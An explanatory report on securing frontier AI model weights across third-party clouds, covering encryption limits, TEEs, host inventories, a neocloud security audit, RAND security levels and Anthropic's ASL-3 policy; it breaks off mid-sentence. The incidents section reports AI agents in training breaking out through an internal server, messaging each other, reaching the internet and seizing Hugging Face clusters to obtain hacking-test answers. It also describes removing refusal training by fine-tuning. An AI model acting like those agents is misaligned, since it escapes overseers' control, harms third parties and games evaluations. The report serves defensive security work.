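# Protecting frontier model weights across many third-party clouds

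## What model weights are and why rented machines expose them

Model weight security means keeping the learned numbers that make up an AI model from anyone the model's owner has not authorised to have them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time. It is hardest when the company that trained a model runs it on someone else's computers. AI companies commonly rent computing power from cloud companies, and some offer the same model through several clouds, so usable copies of the weights are in many buildings with different owners.

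### Weights, inference and the size of a copy

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them over a huge body of data until the outputs are good, so they store what the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The research organisation RAND (2024), which proposed a five-level scale of weight security, studied the weights because they combine the results of that spending on computing power, data and better algorithms.

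Inference means running the finished model. Software first splits the user's prompt into tokens (four tokens make about three English words), which the language model processes. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each new token. Each pass consists mostly of multiplying large tables of weights by the numbers that represent the text. The layout and order of these operations make up the model's architecture, which takes up far less space than the weights.

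The size of a copy is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, which fits on an ordinary drive, and two terabytes at two bytes each. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which is about four and a half bits, or a little over half a byte, per parameter.

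RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a small file. Size does help against theft over a network, but it helps much less against someone who can carry a drive out of the building.

### What a thief gains

A thief who has the weights can skip training altogether. By RAND's account only two further things are necessary. One is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The other is the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from their structure. The hardware is on general sale: the model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 accelerators as a compatible platform. (An accelerator is a chip that does the model's arithmetic.)

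The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private normally sells access through an interface, where it can monitor users' requests for abuse, screen them with separate filter models, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access. Stolen weights keep their refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI described this training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

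This evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A thief would have the same technical access to stolen weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the risks as similar. It adds that a thief would lack a legitimate developer's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. Websites can take down a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved it can keep running it or post it again elsewhere. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and possibly a second. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. According to the International AI Safety Report, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented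 as of December 2025. An owner may never notice a theft, though, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on how soon an equally good model is free to download. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight model in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI regards that gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft would take that time away. The estimate rests on two open-weight models and covers only hacking. AISI also cautioned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

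### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a computer processes it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data in use, uses these terms in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022).

Encryption protects weights well at rest and in transit because nobody needs to compute with them in either state. A file of weights can stay encrypted in cloud storage for months while the key is kept elsewhere. On a network, the sender encrypts the weights, the receiver decrypts them, and the machines in between relay data they can't decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore accept that encrypted weights may be kept in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the place where a machine decrypts them.

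To run a model, a server has to decrypt the weights, because it can't calculate with them under ordinary encryption. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the model must multiply it by 4. Encryption replaces the 0.5 with an unrelated string of digits, and multiplying that string by 4 gives nonsense. The decrypted weights stay in the memory of the machine and its accelerators for as long as the model is answering requests, which on a busy service means around the clock. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, says in *Confidential computing* that unauthorised people may read or change data while a cloud service processes it in clear text. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, a cloud provider can read its customers' working memory without restriction even when the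 customers encrypt their storage and network traffic.

### Why the weights cannot simply stay encrypted

One kind of encryption, called homomorphic encryption, does let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. The decrypted result matches what the same operations would have given on the plain numbers (approximately, in the variant that researchers use for language models). The method is slow because each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance, and when the allowance runs out the computer must perform a slow refreshing step called bootstrapping. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds for one such step on an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre accelerator, and their system needed 1,072 of these steps to generate a single token.

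Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 124 million parameters. After every optimisation, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each generated token took another 544. Other groups have run Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) brought the time per generated token to just under 100 seconds, but unlike Kanpak and Unat's system, it does not choose the next token under encryption. For a prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds on one H100 in September 2026. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

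Progress has been fast, but it started from very slow speeds. A trillion-parameter model has 125 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B. If the time grew only in proportion, the 94.5 seconds for one short prompt would become more than three hours, before the model wrote any of its answer.

Speed is the smaller problem, because these systems protect the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the server's weights, and Kanpak and Unat's server also holds them in plain form. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret from the user, but their server still holds them unencrypted. Hiding the weights from the server would require it to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted text. Multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than the alternatives, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving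 Transformer Inference* (2026), and a model performs an enormous number of such multiplications. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed, and the newer figures do not change that for frontier models.

### The model owner, the user and the host

Running a model on a third-party cloud involves three parties: the model owner, which is the company that trained the model; the user, who sends prompts and receives answers; and the host, which owns or operates the machines. Some hosts rent out only computing capacity, on which the model owner builds its own service, while others sell access to the model as a product of their own cloud.

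Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each party wants. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the host and the user. The user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the model owner and the host. The host wants the business, so it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights or the conversations.

Protecting conversations and protecting weights are separate engineering problems, so a system can solve one without the other. A cloud service that advertises private AI may therefore protect its users' conversations well without protecting the model owner's weights at all.

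### The layers of a server

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines rather than physical ones. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical computer into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The table lists the layers from the bottom up and shows who normally controls each one when a model owner rents virtual machines. The accelerator comes last because it sits beside the main processor and has its own memory.

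| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses the machines, with power, cooling, locks and staff | Host |
| Board | Carries the main processor, the memory and the connections between parts | Host, using parts from chip manufacturers |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware before any operating system loads | Host; the processor's manufacturer writes and signs the processor's own firmware |
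| Hypervisor and host operating system | Divide the machine and allot memory to each virtual machine | Host |
| Guest operating system | Runs inside the virtual machine | Model owner |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and answers requests | Model owner |
| Accelerator | Holds the weights in its own memory and does most of the arithmetic | Host owns it; the manufacturer supplies its firmware; the model owner's software uses it |

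Amazon's cloud business, AWS, splits responsibility at the same point. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon controls everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of its buildings, and the customer manages the guest operating system and the applications. The split depends on which service the customer buys. ANSSI warns that it is blurred even for virtual machines, because the firmware that starts them typically comes from the cloud provider.

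The model owner controls only the top of this stack, and a breach in a lower layer can bypass the protections above it. The hypervisor manages the memory that holds the weights, so an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read that memory or alter the owner's software before it starts. Below the hypervisor, someone with physical access to the machine can tap the connections between chips. The weights must also move from the main processor to the accelerator, which may have debugging functions that can dump its memory.

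A data centre that the model owner runs has the same layers, but the staff at every level work for the owner or under its supervision. Renting hands the lower layers to another company's employees and suppliers, and each additional host adds another set of them.

### Four terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read, even with full control of the hypervisor. In common designs, the processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that no software can reach. Confidential computing means running work inside a TEE, with proof that the TEE is genuine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) cautions that the technique does not stop every physical attack and still relies on the security of the data centre.

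Attestation lets a remote party verify what a machine is running. The hardware produces a signed report of its chip, firmware and software, and the remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's published keys. The report identifies software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the software.

A key management system (KMS) holds encryption keys and controls who may use them. A model owner can store its weights encrypted and set the KMS to release the key only to a machine whose attestation report the KMS accepts.

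A side channel is information that leaks through the by-products of a computation, such as its timing, memory traffic or power use. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a program that performs an extra step for every 1 in a secret key, and so draws more power at those moments. Someone measuring the power supply could work out the key without seeing inside the TEE.

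## Listing where the weights run and who can reach them

Before a model owner can protect its weights, it needs a list of every place that holds a copy and the people and computer systems that can reach each one. Making this list was a small task when a developer rented from a single cloud company. By late 2026, Anthropic had contracts or reported deals with about ten companies for machines to train and run Claude, and some of those companies rent their buildings from others.

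### What an inventory records

Each entry first identifies a copy of the weights by model and version, and records whether it is encrypted. Besides the copies on servers that handle users' requests, there are copies in the storage from which servers load the model, in backups, in test environments, and in checkpoints, the snapshots that software saves during training. A memory dump that an engineer keeps after a crash may also contain weights.

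It is more practical to make one entry for each set of machines with the same site, operator, software and administrators than to list every copy of the weights, because whoever can reach one copy in the set can usually reach the rest. Listing copies individually also soon becomes pointless because there can be so many. A large model fills the memory of several accelerators working as a group, and each group holds a full decrypted copy. One data centre that Anthropic rents has over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. If each copy took up 32 GPUs (an invented figure), that site could hold almost 7,000 copies.

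The next entries on the list are the owner's engineers, the host's administrators, and the technicians who replace broken parts. The host's staff belong on the list whether or not they count as insiders, though that affects how the owner defends against them. Computer systems belong on it too, and are easier to overlook. A deployment tool that copies weights to new machines can reach all of them, and so can a monitoring program with administrator rights. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to decide which chips at which cloud company run each piece of work. Such a tool can presumably start programs at many hosts, so a breach of it could be worse than a breach of any one cloud.

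The table shows what an entry might look like. All of its details are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Copies | Model A, version 3: about 400 decrypted copies, one encrypted file in storage |
| Building, power and guards | Property company B, Ohio |
| Owner of the accelerators | Finance company C |
| Operator | Neocloud D, with two outside repair firms |
| Model owner's people | 14 engineers, each needing a colleague's approval |
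| Host's people | 9 network administrators, 30 technicians with physical access |
| Systems | Deployment tool, monitoring program, key service |
| Evidence | Contract; scan of settings on 3 November; no site visit yet |
| Exit | 90 days' notice; drives destroyed on site |

The last line matters because hosts change. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, one SpaceX contract with Anthropic covers two clusters until May 2029, but either side can end it on ninety days' notice. An owner that has not kept track of its storage drives would have little time to find them.

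### Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their models

Nobody outside these companies can see their inventories, but announcements, financial filings and lists of subprocessors (the suppliers that handle a company's customer data) reveal part of them.

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about where Claude runs. When it expanded its partnership with Google, it confirmed that it offers Claude through the three largest general cloud companies, on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. These can be managed services, in which the cloud company runs the model and sells access to it. One cloud can also offer two arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Claude on AWS*, Amazon fully manages Claude in Bedrock and keeps the inference inside its own security boundary, while Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service with Amazon's login and billing. A list of where the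 weights run needs separate entries for these two, even though a customer may see little difference on the invoice.

Anthropic also rents capacity for its own use. When it announced a larger agreement with Amazon, it said it trains and serves Claude on more than one million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. It also took the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre run by SpaceX, which has its own AI business. In announcing that deal, Anthropic also confirmed agreements with Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack, a neocloud, which is a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.

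The evidence for other neoclouds is mixed. Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 disclosed a $34.9 billion server lease with Lambda, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026). Lambda had missed the date for completing the data centre, so Anthropic could cancel, though it had no plans to. CoreWeave announced its own agreement in a press release. Press reports are the source for three more:

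- Nscale, 460 megawatts over six years, from Kobie (2026), in *Reports*
- Volta, $10 billion over six years, from Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*
- Rum Group, a company with roots in social media, $13.7 billion over six years, from The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group*, which relied on one unnamed person

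A week-old company has no security record for a customer to examine. But a signed contract does not mean the weights are already on site. Much of the capacity in these deals opens in 2027 or later, and until then the right entry is "planned".

OpenAI's map is similar, though more of it comes from press reports. OpenAI's subprocessor list of April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) named Microsoft as a cloud supplier in 16 countries, including Norway, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI also had deals with CoreWeave and Google and was using data centres built by Oracle, chiefly a campus in Abilene, Texas, with room for 450,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* adds Amazon to the list of suppliers.

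Google is both model owner and host when it runs its Gemini models in its own cloud, but its inventory still needs more than one entry. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, include Google among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds, though they do not say what it runs on them. Since 2025 Google has also offered Gemini on customers' own premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Google has to protect its weights there even though the customer controls physical access.

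Subprocessor lists are a useful but coarse check on all this. StackPosture (2026), a website that tracks vendors' security documents, counted 18 subprocessors on Anthropic's list in June, including a Palantir cloud for the government version of Claude. A copy of the list kept by ConductAtlas gives the location of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as "Worldwide". Because these lists exist to protect customer data, a site that only trains models or stores weights might never appear on one.

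### Who controls each layer

The table gives the usual division of control in each arrangement. Contracts can change any of it.

| Arrangement | Building | Hardware and firmware | Hypervisor | Network | Administrator accounts | Where subcontractors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service on a hyperscaler | Host or its landlord | Host | Host | Host | Host | Leased sites, repairs, guards |
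| Virtual machines on a hyperscaler | Host or its landlord | Host | Host | Host runs the cables and switches; model owner sets rules for its virtual network | Host below the guest operating system, model owner above | As above |
| Bare machines from a neocloud | Often a landlord | Neocloud operates; a lender may own | None | Neocloud | Model owner on the machines, neocloud on the management network | Landlord, lender, installers, repairs |
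| Another AI company's data centre | That company | That company | None if the machines are bare | That company | Set by contract | The other company's own suppliers |
| Site leased for the model owner | Development partner | Leased | Model owner's choice | Set by contract | Mostly the model owner; partner for the building | Landlord, lender, site manager |
| Customer's own premises | Customer | Customer or equipment maker | Supplied with the product | Customer | Split between customer and supplier | Equipment maker, installer |

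A model owner can inspect the least when its model runs on a managed service. According to AWS's Bedrock documentation, the model's developer delivers the model, and Amazon copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team runs, one for each region. The developer has no access to those accounts. This prevents a thief inside the developer's organization from reaching Amazon's copies, but it also means the developer must rely on what Amazon tells it to keep an inventory of them.

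A cloud host that competes with a model's developer has an added motive to steal the weights. Forlini reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might learn things about its business that would help them. The warning was about business strategy and computing needs, not theft of weights, and all three companies have also invested in Anthropic. Still, the competition is a reason to record which of a host's employees work on rival models.

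Anthropic's newest arrangement, Anthropic Direct, gives it control over more of the stack, but partners obtain the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres. Anthropic leases the computing capacity for $125.2 billion over five years.

Finance can split ownership further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in company disclosures that Anthropic's suppliers have raised debt for five data centres and more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Cape Fear Advisors found a finance vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* describes a vehicle of the same size but says that its chips come from Broadcom and are separate from Google's TPUs. Press coverage is a poor basis for an inventory because trade analysts disagree about which chips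 a lender owns.

Converge Digest expects that vehicle to supply much of the hardware at Fluidstack's campuses, some of which depend on leases with Cipher Mining. On such a campus, one company could own the building, another could own the chips, and a third could run the machines. A lender's staff may never go inside, but the lender can have the right to repossess the hardware, so the weights' owner needs to know what is stored on it.

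### Extra chip families and regions

Anthropic runs Claude on four families of accelerator: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's GPUs. Each family has its own firmware, drivers and repair supply chain. The model's owner must prepare the model separately for each family, which creates more weight files, and must track each family's security updates. Nanos and colleagues, whose audit of cloud providers appears below, found a surge in published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, but thought heavier use was a better explanation than AI bug-hunting. The families also differ in how well they can isolate a running model.

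The type of chip used to be a fair guide to who operated the data centre, because TPUs ran in Google's data centres and Trainium ran in Amazon's. Other companies now lease TPUs for their own sites, so an inventory has to record the chip and the operator separately.

Listing each region separately multiplies the entries again. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes three types of address for reaching Claude there. A regional address keeps each request within one area, such as a part of the eastern United States. A multi-region address spreads requests across the US or the EU. A global address sends them wherever Google has spare capacity, so requests can go to Belgium when a region in Iowa is busy. That only helps if servers in Belgium already hold the weights or can load them quickly.

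Customers' legal requirements also mean the weights must run in more places. A bank that must keep its data in Europe needs a copy of the model there, even if American data centres have room. By default, Anthropic may route customers' traffic to the US and to selected countries in Europe, Asia and Australia, but it stores their data in the US. It has said that it chooses democratic countries with secure supply chains for new capacity. Each additional country adds buildings, technicians and courts that the list must cover.

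### SemiAnalysis's audit of 25 providers

The most detailed public evidence about security at neoclouds comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They looked, with a customer's access, for outdated software and wrong settings, not for new flaws. Some of the flaws they found had been public for more than three years.

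Their findings fall into four classes, from least to most serious:

- They could see information about other customers, through open management networks, poorly separated data networks and storage, and monitoring dashboards with too much authority.
- They broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers and gained full administrator control. (A container is a packaged program that shares an operating system with its neighbours.)
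- They could read other customers' data, including traffic on inference services open to the public.
- At one provider, several faults together let them run their own code in another customer's environment. They demonstrated this on a second account of their own.

The last provider had shared its cluster's control software among customers, against its maker's advice, and the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. One customer was a well-known inference company. An attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts and change the answers they received.

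At one provider, a single credential behind a monitoring dashboard gave access to every customer's logs. On another provider's network, the testers could list 532 machines and endpoints, some of whose names revealed other customers. A third provider had one key that gave administrator access to every machine in the cluster, and an inventory should record this kind of access.

The exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions and AI labs. At one provider, it also belonged to the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. Nanos and colleagues do not report reaching a frontier model's weights.

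According to the article, frontier labs avoid much of this by renting bare-metal clusters, which are whole physical machines without the host's hypervisor. The labs also insist on "zero-trust" policies, under which no person or machine gets access just for being on the internal network, and generally limit the neocloud's operators to read-only access. The article names no labs or contracts to support this, but it fits the kinds of failure found. For example, another customer can't break out of a container on a machine that only the lab uses.

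However, bare metal leaves the shared networks and the host's physical access in place. It also makes an audit finding about network cards more important. Many AI servers have a network card that is a small computer with its own operating system, and it can enforce the separation between customers. On at least one host, the testers found an open path from the customer's side into the card. Reinstalling the server does not reinstall the card, so one customer's tampering could still be there when the next customer arrives.

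The testers reported every finding to the provider concerned and set a 90-day deadline. Before each deadline, either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. The intelligence agency's provider took less than a week, while the one with the shared control software needed several reminders over a few months. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers told those providers' customers and investors. They recommend that providers track security bulletins automatically instead of relying on monthly updates, use stronger separation than containers alone, block customer access to management networks and network cards, and reinstall the cards' software between customers.

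Readers outside those companies can check little of this. SemiAnalysis does not name the providers behind the serious failures, though it does name Microsoft's Azure for a much smaller problem, an outdated NVIDIA driver. It also does not say how many providers failed in each class, so its headline claim about "most" neoclouds is hard to test. SemiAnalysis sells research and publishes ratings of these same providers, and the article previewed its next ratings. The specific findings are credible, since the testers describe them closely and the providers fixed the problems, but they don't give a failure rate that a model owner could apply to its own hosts.

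### Intrusions and insider cases in 2025 and 2026

The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 have mostly involved suppliers, credentials and designs, and none of them is a confirmed theft of weights.

In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied names, email addresses and usage details from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI, and so did not reach its weights.

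The clearest insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the supercomputers built from them. Such files would help someone understand the machines that hold model weights, though the case did not concern the weights themselves.

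An intrusion that began inside OpenAI is a reason to list AI agents among the parties with access, and to include minor systems such as package servers in the inventory. In May 2026, according to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into an internal server for software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and by 26 May had reached the internet through it. OpenAI found the problem on 4 July and fixed it, but the agents were back four days later. From 9 July they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and gained administrator control of several of its clusters. Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July. OpenAI said the models had been trying to find the answers to a hacking test, which they took from Hugging Face's database. The timeline also includes stolen credentials and source code, but no stolen weights.

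More suppliers suffered breaches in the autumn. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a breach at Fireworks, an inference company, that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber; a breach at Lightning AI; and an attack through LiteLLM, software that many developers use to connect to models. They do not say whether the intruders reached weights in any of the three incidents. They argue that Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers, have made neoclouds and inference companies more attractive targets. If they are right, smaller hosts face attackers whose main target is a frontier developer.

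### How small risks add up across hosts

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so every additional host adds risk. Nobody has published real probabilities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model owner uses five hosts, each host has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that exposes the weights, and the hosts fail independently. The chance that all five stay safe for a year is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one fails.

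If one host's chance of losing the weights rises to 10%, the chance that all five stay safe drops to 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 86.5%, and the total risk rises to 13.5%. Even if the owner made the other four hosts perfectly secure, it would still face a 10% risk. Dropping the weak host would reduce the total to 3.9%. Over five years the difference grows, with a total risk of about 22% for five good hosts and 52% when one of the five is weak.

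Real hosts are unlikely to fail independently. Many use the same NVIDIA drivers and network cards, several may employ the same repair firm, and all run the model owner's software. Sharing these things does not by itself increase the chance that at least one host fails. If each of five hosts has a 1% chance of failing, that combined chance must be between 1%, if all five always fail together, and 5%, if no two ever do.

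Estimates made host by host can leave out risks that the hosts share. Suppose a flaw in the owner's deployment tool adds a separate 2% chance per year of exposing the weights at every host. The total for the five good hosts rises from 4.9% to 6.8%, and better security at any one of them would not remove the extra risk. An attack method that works at one neocloud may also work at the next, and a group that fails against a hyperscaler can turn to the newest company on the list.

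## Deciding which attackers to defend against

After listing who can reach the weights, a model owner has to decide which attackers to defend against before it chooses its defences. Ordinary products and good habits can keep out casual hackers, but keeping out a determined intelligence agency may require a different kind of data centre. Most companies and researchers describe this decision in the terms that RAND proposed in 2024.

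### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND built its framework from published cases and from interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. It divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the attacker's money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one state agency might run most of its operations at OC4 and reserve OC5 for a few targets.

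Each security level has the same number as the attacker class it should stop. The measures are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access limits and logs, multifactor authentication, regular updates, a cloud provider's normal building security |
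| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2): skilled individuals, and capable groups on low-priority work | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a KMS, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), along with well-funded terrorists and industrial spies | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, searches for hidden devices, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
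| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4), of which the top countries can run over 100 a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Stored weights on a fully isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, eight independent layers |

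RAND is more cautious about the top level than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, whereas SL5 only requires that someone could plausibly claim so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that it would take help from national security agencies. (Work on a draft SL5 standard has since begun.)

RAND's framework first covers insiders at SL3. It leaves them out of SL2 even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs, which work very differently. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 list combines the measures for both.

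### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is a way someone could get closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known flaws in software nobody has updated; zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about |
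| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; using passwords that have leaked |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption; a deliberate backdoor in a product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; extra copies with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels; wiretaps |
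| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment; vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes; extortion; placing a spy as a job candidate |

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, so it understates the odds for an attacker who can try many times. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so an owner needs to address those eight only if it is aiming for SL4 or above.

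These scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about side channels, physical access, supply chains and spies, where renting machines makes the most difference. They also disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially, and AI models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

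States build attack tools once and use them many times, so RAND considers it misleading to judge their attacks by the cost of developing them from scratch, as security teams often do. If a software flaw costs $500,000 to find, an agency that already knows about it can exploit it against one more target for far less.

### Where hosts fit in RAND's framework

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, but several involve hosts. One of the five settings it considered is on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. At SL1 an owner may rely on a cloud provider's data centres, and RAND notes that using a modern cloud gives companies a good deal of protection. At SL2 the owner must review its suppliers' security. At SL3 the suppliers' security has to match the owner's own, and RAND applies this to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. By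 that rule, an owner that sends its weights to a less secure host cannot reach SL3, however well it protects its own offices.

The level definitions do not specify whether a host's employees count as insiders. RAND's example of an insider is a company employee, which could mean an employee of the model's developer or of the host. RAND's single scale also fits hosts poorly, because it places industrial spies in OC3 even though spies working for the host could have physical access that many state agencies would struggle to get. RAND advises readers to adjust their defences when an attacker differs from the standard description.

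### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

The best-documented disagreement about hosts concerns an Anthropic commitment. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for more capable models. These are separate from RAND's levels, though the policy cites RAND's report as guidance. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3. That standard was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Only its security requirements applied to the second group.

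Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that a model under ASL-3 would be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its weights. It divided attackers as follows:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | States that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an insider |
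| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| Internal employees, for "basic" insider risk | Insiders working for a state |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

A footnote to "internal employees" classed insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and as basic if they had neither. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

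Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders when version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic gave two reasons. It thought large-scale weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. The second reason is weak if a thief publishes the weights, because one employee's theft could then give everyone an unguarded copy.

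### The dispute of November 2025

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, argued that Anthropic was probably violating this policy. Anthropic had just added Microsoft to the clouds that offer Claude. His argument had four steps:

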